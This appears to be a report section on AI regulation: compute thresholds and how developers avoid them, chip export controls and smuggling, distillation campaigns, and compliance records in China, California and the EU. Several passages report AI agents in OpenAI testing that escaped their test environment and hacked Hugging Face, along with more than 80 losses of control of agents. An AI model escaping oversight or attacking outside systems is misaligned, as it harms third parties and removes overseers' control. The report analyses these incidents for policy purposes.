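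A small amount of smuggling can also be enough to undermine a rule about individual models. California's duties begin at 10^26 operations, which about 32,000 H100s can perform in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Those chips would make up 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power and less than 0.2% of the world's total.

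## Lawful ways under a numerical threshold

Chinese companies can also get American computing power without breaking any law. They can buy chips that fall just short of the export limits, or rent better chips that stay in another country. AI developers can similarly avoid a rule's duties by training a model with slightly less computation than the threshold. Noncompliance statistics don't count this avoidance, so a rule that everyone obeys may still cover little of what lawmakers intended.

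### Firms with 49 employees

Economists detect avoidance of size limits by counting the firms of each size. The number normally falls smoothly as size increases, so there should be only slightly fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. A sudden drop at exactly the size where a rule begins is hard to explain without the rule.

French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that manufacturing firms with 49 employees outnumbered those with 50 by more than two to one. From the size of this distortion in firm sizes, the paper estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

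Some of those firms were probably larger than they said. The headcounts came from the firms' own tax filings. In 2022, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared such filings with payroll records and found much weaker clustering in the payroll records. Many firms had apparently evaded the rules by declaring 49 employees when they had more.

After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, American banks also bunched below the limit. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used the bunching to estimate what the duties cost. The cost was substantial but well below what banks had reported, which is a reason to discount AI companies' own estimates of what new rules would cost them.

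Looking for a shortage of models just above 10^26 operations won't work as a test for threshold avoidance in frontier AI. With perhaps 40 covered models a year, such a shortage could easily be chance, and developers don't have to publish training compute for models below the threshold.

### Chips built to the limit

Export limits on chips have produced the clearest example of avoidance in AI. The October 2022 rules applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. About a month later, Nvidia introduced the A800, a version of the A100 with slower data exchange and largely unchanged processing performance.

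| Chip | Limits it was built to fit | What Nvidia cut | When Washington restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | October 2022 | Data exchange with other chips, to 400 GB per second | October 2023 |
| H20 | October 2023 | Processing performance, to about 15% of an H100's | April 2025 |

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data speed and set limits on processing performance and on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia's H20 complied with those limits but had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model. Under both the old and new rules, Nvidia reduced the capabilities that were limited and kept as much other performance as it could.

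The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final run. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for a frontier run, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold.

According to Epoch AI, China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction. Those chips amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

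Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department raised the limit. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that officials may now license chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200, case by case, as long as exports stay below half the volume shipped to American customers. IFP estimated that this could allow up to one million chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the policy changed. A shipment of H200s that would have been illegal without a licence in 2024 is legal today if the trader obtains one, and that change alone could account for some of any future fall in smuggling.

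### Renting chips that stay abroad

Export controls restrict the movement of chips, so a Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia over the internet generally doesn't need a licence. Grunewald says this is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Epoch AI adds that restrictions on particular uses and customers still apply. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, but renting was still generally legal in November.

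Companies can also stay just within the ownership test. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that rented chips to Alibaba, borrowed money from Alibaba and put up its Malaysian business as collateral, according to reports that Grunewald cites. A lender with such a claim can have much of an owner's control without being the owner. If investigators concluded that Alibaba or another Chinese company really owned the chips, the rentals could be violations.

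Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The remote share depends on the smuggling estimate. If smuggled chips are a third of the computing power inside China, as Epoch AI estimates, and "almost half" means 48% of everything China can use, then remote access supplies about 22%. ChinaTalk's lower figure for smuggling, 16% of everything China can use, would leave about 32%. These sources cover different dates, so a fifth to a third is a rough range, but even a fifth is a lot of computing power to get through a lawful route around a control.

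### The same result with a sixth of the computation

A fixed threshold can lose coverage even if no developer tries to avoid it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale and related it to training computation:

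C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability, F is the computation used to train it, and k is how much capability rises with computation. The remaining term, b, measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, Ho and colleagues found an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

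e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The number of operations needed would fall below Europe's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

The rate is very uncertain, with Ho and colleagues' estimates ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mostly because the three Llama generations gave different values of k. Hernandez and Brown's earlier paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found a much slower rate. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses that slower rate and still warns that the threshold will drift away from the capability it was meant to capture.

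| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations to match a 10^26 model after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

Small developers may not get the full benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, while Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of improvement at every scale. That makes the lower right corner of the table the least reliable. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues may understate the benefit because they left out distilled models, which need less compute than most other ways of matching an existing model.

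A fixed threshold can still cover more models over time. The law firm Orrick notes in its guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that growing investment could push more developers over the threshold, and IFP puts the growth in computation for frontier training at about fivefold a year since 2020. The number of models above 10^26 may rise while the models just below it become more capable every year.

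### Most Claude models were below the line

Outsiders had generally assumed that the leading models were well above 10^26 operations. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25, saying it was about one-hundredth of the figure for leading models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the main worry was that the rule would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories.

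Four days later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes training after the initial phase.

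Most of the year's Claude releases therefore fell outside SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, probably exceed it.

Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and nothing in his statement suggests that Anthropic kept its models small because of the law. But a company that did want to stay below the threshold could easily have released leading models.

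The same thread shows how hard it is for outsiders to check the count. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would have put them over the threshold. The error may come partly from the number format. Chips can calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and according to Nesov, Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Assuming the wrong format could therefore make an estimate wrong by a factor of four, on top of any error about utilisation.

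California's law also has limits unrelated to computation. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. It has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

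### Computation that the count leaves out

A developer could train a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then use another 2 × 10^25 to train a small one on a trillion words of the large model's output. After this process, called distillation, the small model may perform nearly as well as the large one on many tasks. If only the computation for its own training is counted, the small model is well under California's threshold.

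The European count is broader because a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, along with the initial training and fine-tuning. If each word takes about 2 × 10^12 operations to generate, a trillion words add 2 × 10^24, raising the small model's total by only 10%. Most of the computation went into training the large model, and the recital doesn't list that training. Developers routinely distil their own models. Distilling a rival's model, as American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing through fake accounts, can break the rival's terms of use without crossing any compute threshold.

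A developer can also use more computation after a model is deployed, by letting it work longer on each problem. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that raising the computing budget of AI agents changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. The European recital covers only activities before deployment, so a developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 operations could make it considerably more useful in this way without adding to the legal total.

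A company that modifies another developer's model may use very little computation of its own. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could add 1.5 × 10^25, a quarter as much, and remain outside the provider rules. On a plain reading, a third company could then add another quarter. Further training by the original developer, by contrast, counts towards the same model.

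The one-third rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt existing models. But it also exempts any modification that uses little enough compute, even one that makes a model dangerous, for example by removing its refusal to help with weapons. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, so a judge could set a different threshold.

### What staying small costs a developer

French firms near 50 employees had a modest reason to stay small and could do so by hiring one person fewer. AI developers who shrink a training run to stay under a threshold lose capability, and Ho and colleagues' equation gives a rough estimate of how much. Halving a run from 2 × 10^26 operations to 10^26 lowers capability by 0.168 × ln(2), or about 0.12 units. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the smaller model would be about two and a half months behind the larger one.

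That is far more than it costs to publish a transparency report, so a developer would have little reason to shrink a training run to avoid SB 53. A company already planning to finish near the threshold might still stop slightly early.

A licence that delayed release would give developers more reason to stay below a threshold. Six months of frontier progress is about 0.28 units, the same loss as cutting computation fivefold. If officials took six months to approve models above a threshold, a developer planning a run of 4 × 10^26 operations might do better to train with 9 × 10^25 and release at once. The break-even cut ranges from about fourfold to tenfold across the values of k in the Llama data. The burden a threshold triggers therefore matters as much as its height, and slow licensing would probably produce much more clustering below the threshold than reporting rules do.

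### Keeping the threshold as a first filter

The main defence of compute thresholds is that nothing else is as easy to apply before a model exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that training compute correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before they start, and that outsiders can in principle check it. They called it an imperfect measure of risk and wanted it used only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

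The filter also costs little for everyone it excludes. A run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation costs about $280 million at $4 an hour, the price IFP gives for renting an H200 at the end of 2025. No university laboratory will spend that much unknowingly, so it doesn't need a lawyer to confirm that it can ignore the law.

Lawmakers can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The criteria on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which are close to Heim and Koessler's, favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the present definition falls short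 on outside verification. The legislature would still have to act on any recommendation. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. To keep pace with a sixfold yearly gain, California would need a threshold of 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years. A run of that size would cost under $8 million at the same rental price, which hundreds of companies could afford. The threshold would then no longer exclude small developers, and the state would have many more companies to inspect. The deterrence model predicts more evasion under those conditions.

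### Other triggers

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. This loss is often expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A more efficient algorithm achieves a lower loss with the same computation, so efficiency gains would not help a model avoid a limit based on loss. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) called the measure "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

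Kaplan supports sharing the measure but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A developer could lawfully stop pretraining just short of a loss limit and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, just as it could lawfully stop at 9 × 10^25 operations.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. A model that could carry out a serious cyberattack would stay in scope even if its developer used less computation. To escape the rule, the developer would have to make the model look weaker than it is, which is evasion rather than lawful avoidance. A capability trigger could therefore raise the recorded noncompliance rate while covering more of the dangerous models.

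Tests also have a lawful loophole, because results depend on how much computation the tester allows. AISI's earlier results suggested that modest limits understate what models can do on hacking tasks. A rule that didn't fix the amount of computation would let developers choose a small amount. Tests are also getting less reliable as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Finally, a developer learns the result only after training, too late for a rule meant to apply before training begins.

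Triggers based on company size don't require measuring models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for them in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment and suggested spending on AI research as one possible test. Under SB 53, revenue already determines which developers owe the heavier duties. If the law dropped the compute test and kept the revenue test, it would cover all of Anthropic's models, however efficiently the company trained them.

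A company can get under a financial limit by moving work to a separate firm, which is why California counts affiliates' revenue. It could still pay an independent partner to train a model. But a laboratory that spends tens of billions of dollars can't plausibly get under the FRONTIER Act's limit of $1 billion over three years, and accountants and investors check its spending. The main gap is a small company that distils or modifies a powerful model for a few million dollars. Neither a spending trigger nor today's compute thresholds would cover that company, and a capability test would cover it only if officials knew the model existed.

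## Compliance with the first AI rules

The record of compliance with the AI rules in force in China, California and the EU consists of regulators' notices, one watchdog's complaints and a lawsuit. It doesn't include a noncompliance rate for any of the three. Companies' voluntary promises and the terms AI developers set for their customers provide some further evidence.

### Filings in China

The first figure below comes from the state news agency Xinhua's report *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and the second from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The latest figure comes from the regulator's own notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

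| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | not given |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

An app that simply calls somebody else's filed model doesn't need its own filing. It registers with a local office of the regulator instead.

Companies filed 450 services in the 11 months to February 2026 and 449 in the next eight, so the pace rose from about 41 a month to 56. The best-known services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, were already on the list in March 2025. Filing seems to have become a normal part of launching an AI service in China.

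A growing register doesn't show that a larger share of services comply, as was true of Citizens Band licences in 1975. The number of AI services is growing too, and the regulator's notice contains no estimate of how many should have filed. An app must prominently display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, so rivals and customers can spot violators when the number is missing.

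### Why the removals are not a noncompliance rate

Chinese regulators also run campaigns against AI products that break the rules. In a campaign that began in April 2025, they had acted against more than 3,500 products by 20 June, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*. A second campaign began in April 2026 and had removed more than 14,000 by early July, according to *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026), in which the regulatory news service MLex summarizes an official statement.

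The 14,000 removed products and the 2,200 filed or registered by October can't be used to work out what share of Chinese AI products were illegal, because the two numbers count different things. Combining them would give an implausible 86%. The 2025 campaign covered face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels on AI-generated content as well as unregistered services. An app that undresses people in photographs is illegal whether or not its maker files, and a service that has filed can still leave off a label. Many of the removed products were also tiny, including mini-programs, which run inside another app, and AI agents, which a user can often set up on a platform in minutes.

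Shanghai's figures from the 2025 campaign include separate counts for some of these violations. The technology news site TechNode reported that officials there had taken down about 2,700 noncompliant AI agents, registered 82 large models and 87 applications, and penalised three services for failing to meet registration requirements. Those three are 1.7% of the 172 services registered or penalised, but this is only a penalty rate, since officials may have missed other unregistered services or let them register late without punishment. Even so, registration failures seem to have accounted for very few of the cases Shanghai pursued.

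The 2026 total is also hard to interpret because MLex lists 1,300 noncompliant AI products and nine open-source datasets in addition to the 14,000 illegal products, without explaining how "noncompliant" differs from "illegal." If the 1,300 were the products with paperwork failures, they would be about 8% of the combined total, assuming the categories don't overlap.

The fourfold increase between the campaigns also does not mean that violations became four times as common. By 2026, local authorities had stepped up technical screening and routine audits, which would raise the detection rate, and there were more AI products to inspect. The regulators also had a reason to report a large total, since they were measuring their own success.

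### Missing labels on three well-known apps

The violators also included a large developer. In April 2026 the regulator announced penalties for CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly. All three belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's largest AI developers. TechNode reported that the authorities had ordered regulatory interviews, corrections, formal warnings and stricter accountability for the staff responsible, and mentioned no fine.

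Anyone who looked at the apps' output could have seen that labels were missing, so omitting them was a poor way to hide anything. ByteDance may have been careless, or it may have expected only a small penalty for weak labelling. If the penalty was a warning and an order to fix the problem, that expectation was correct. The regulator already knew who ran the apps and what they did.

### Two accusations against OpenAI under SB 53

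SB 53 lets a large developer write its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, then requires the developer to follow it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules.

The first accusation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. It concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

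OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model lacked that ability. OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and found them unambiguous.

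OpenAI had published its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model, so this was not evasion, though it may have been noncompliance. SB 53 leaves companies to write their own rules, and a company interpreting those rules when it wants to release a product has an obvious reason to read them leniently.

The second accusation is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier in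 any category. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not cover loss of control, so it has no equivalent to the new framework's assessment of that risk. For the other three categories, a court might accept that the assessments under the older framework were equivalent. It might also decide that promising to assign a tier did not oblige OpenAI to publish it. Neither defence explains what OpenAI did about loss of control, and this accusation looks considerably stronger than the first.

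The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or $3 million for three. The accusations concern only one company, so they don't give a noncompliance rate for large developers. Calculating one would require the same check on all the others. The accusations do show that outsiders can detect this kind of violation with little effort, by comparing two sets of public documents.

In February the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating the first accusation. By early December 2026 California had announced no penalty under SB 53.

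### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

California did act against OpenAI, but over the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena and said it was also monitoring compliance with state law across the AI industry (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

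On 16 November Bonta sued. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state had said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

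The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It would have to prove 200 violations by each for the total to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single fine under SB 53. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, or at most a third. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

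The other two-thirds may not be violations. SB 53 requires reports only of critical safety incidents, and if the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, most of the others probably didn't either. OpenAI may also have discovered many of the incidents late, while reviewing old tests after July. Still, the figures fit the pattern in the tax studies, where people disclosed much less of what only they could see. The comparison is loose, since the tax filers had a duty to report and OpenAI may not have had one.

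The complaint cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI can't report incidents it hasn't noticed, so the true number may be higher than 80 even if its answers to the state were honest.

These are still allegations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. If he is right about the other laboratories, the gap between known and disclosed incidents may be common in the industry, but no other company has faced a similar public count.

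### Signatures and questions in the European Union

The EU offers developers a code of practice as a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. By the time those duties began in August 2025, 26 organisations had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

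Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties as one that does. Meta's refusal to sign was therefore neither noncompliance nor evasion. However, the Commission has to use other means to find out how Meta complies, which takes more work.

Model notification is harder to assess because developers notify the Commission privately. Calculating a noncompliance rate requires both the number of models notified and the number that should have been. The second number depends on training computation, which outsiders have often misjudged. Most of the leading developers' main models are probably far enough above the threshold of 10^25 operations that these errors matter little, but they would matter more for smaller developers and for models trained with unusually efficient methods.

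The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

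More than 30 providers received a request for information, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data. A misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

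A missing summary is as easy to spot as a missing label. But some may be lawful for now, because providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Being on the list of 30 is also weak evidence of a violation, since a regulator with new powers would reasonably start by writing to everyone.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after finding that the documents the two companies had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions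 OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

It is unclear whether the companies broke the AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, the EU has the same gap as California. No fine or withdrawal order had been announced by early December, four months after the powers took effect. That is too soon to draw conclusions, since the investigation of the Super Micro chip scheme took years.

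### Scores for voluntary promises

Companies also made promises about AI safety before most of these laws existed. In 2023 and 2024, 16 of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments by applying a detailed rubric to what each had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, at 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54%.

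The study measured disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero for weight security. The 52% average therefore doesn't mean a 48% noncompliance rate. Companies have decent reasons to keep security arrangements private, which probably partly explains the 17% score. The commitments were also vague. Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be more specific, and that companies publish evidence of how they meet them that others can verify.

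OpenAI's first place is compatible with the accusations in California, because a company that publishes a lot gives outsiders more promises to compare with its conduct. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting its risk tiers only because OpenAI had published a framework that promised them. Counting accusations would therefore make the more open companies look worse than they are.

Compliance is easier to measure when a promise has a yes-or-no answer. By 2025, 20 companies had joined a pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework for their most advanced models. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so eight, or 40%, had not kept the promise. Several of the eight may never have trained a frontier model, and the leading American developers had all published. California now legally requires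 large developers to publish a framework.

### Distillation against the terms of use

Some access rules come from the developers. American AI companies forbid customers from using their models' output to train competing models, and some block customers in China. These are contract terms, so breaking them is not a crime in itself.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

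The companies allegedly bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers, and used software that switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Anthropic had described similar tactics in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for a single account to pass for a heavy but ordinary user.

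If these accounts are accurate, this is evasion in the full sense, by large and well-known companies. However, the accusers are American agencies and a competitor, and the advisory's dates can't all be right. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used those models later for something else.

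Chinese officials have not directly answered the charge about terms of use. Reuters reported in November 2026 that they had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. It is one, and the American agencies agree that it is generally legitimate, but the dispute is over whether the companies disguised themselves to get the data. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several reasons for the companies' progress, whereas the advisory calls it the core of their strategy.

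The deterrence model explains this well. Distillation saves a developer much of the cost of creating training data, while the usual penalty is a closed account, which the developer can replace within minutes. An American company is also unlikely to be able to enforce its terms in a Chinese court. But if the same developers don't file a service at home, it could lose access to the whole Chinese market. DeepSeek appears both on the Chinese regulator's list of filed services and in the American advisory.

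A company's tendency to obey can vary with who makes the rule. The distillation evidence suggests that s, the share who would comply without enforcement, can be low even among prominent AI developers when a foreign competitor sets the rule. A developer that files promptly with its own government may ignore a foreign government's threshold, particularly if it sells nothing in that country.

### Disputes over content and timing

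Most of the accusations against large developers concern products that the authorities already knew about. ByteDance's apps lacked labels, OpenAI's safety reports lacked risk tiers, and some providers in Europe had published no summary of their training data. No regulator in the three jurisdictions has publicly accused a frontier developer of hiding a model that it should have reported. Large developers mostly file and publish, and the disputes are about whether they published enough, met the deadlines, and followed what they wrote.

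This is decent evidence about models sold to the public. A developer can hardly offer a frontier model to millions of customers without the regulator finding out, and the same publicity brings in the revenue that makes the model worth training.

This compliance record is much weaker evidence about models that stay inside a company. A secret training run would leave no missing label or blank section for a watchdog to find. Staff might reveal it, but the OpenAI case is a reason to lower the earlier estimate of a 63% chance that at least one of 100 people would talk. The state learned of more than 80 losses of control by asking the company, when the public knew of 27. Some employees must have known about the rest. Few people may have known about each incident, and a large training run involves many more. Still, information of obvious public interest can stay inside a frontier developer until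 an official with legal powers demands it.

The record of timing is also short, since SB 53 has applied for 11 months and the EU's enforcement powers for four. The incidents that led to the lawsuit happened during internal testing, when neither law clearly requires the developer to tell anyone. If lawmakers extend the rules to that stage, as OpenAI has asked California to do, companies will have to report events that only they can observe, and the recorded noncompliance rate could rise without any change in their behaviour.

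## Before-and-after evidence on technical checks

Some rules are enforced by technical checks that are supposed to stop or expose violators without relying on anyone to volunteer information. Engineers have built such checks into phone networks, Wi-Fi equipment, computer games and Android phones, and Nvidia has started checking where some of its AI chips are. We can test a check by comparing behaviour before and after its introduction, but anything else that changed at the same time can also affect the comparison.

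### Smuggled phones in Pakistan

Every mobile phone has a 15-digit identity number, called an IMEI, which it sends to the network when it connects. In 2018 Pakistan's telecom regulator, the PTA, began using these numbers to shut out smuggled and counterfeit phones. Its system collects the numbers that appear on the country's networks, sorts them by whether the phone is lawful, and gives mobile operators lists of phones to block. The FCC had considered something similar for CB radios in 1975. But CB radios can communicate directly with each other, while a phone is of little use if every network blocks it.

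Khalid, in *Device Identification Registration and Blocking System*, an article by a member of the PTA's staff, reports how many phones reached Pakistan's shops lawfully:

| Year | Lawful commercial supply | Assembled in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21.6 million | 0.3 million |
| 2017 | 19.8 million | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 17.2 million | 5.2 million |
| 2019 | 28.0 million | 11.7 million |
| 2020 | 38.1 million | 13.1 million |

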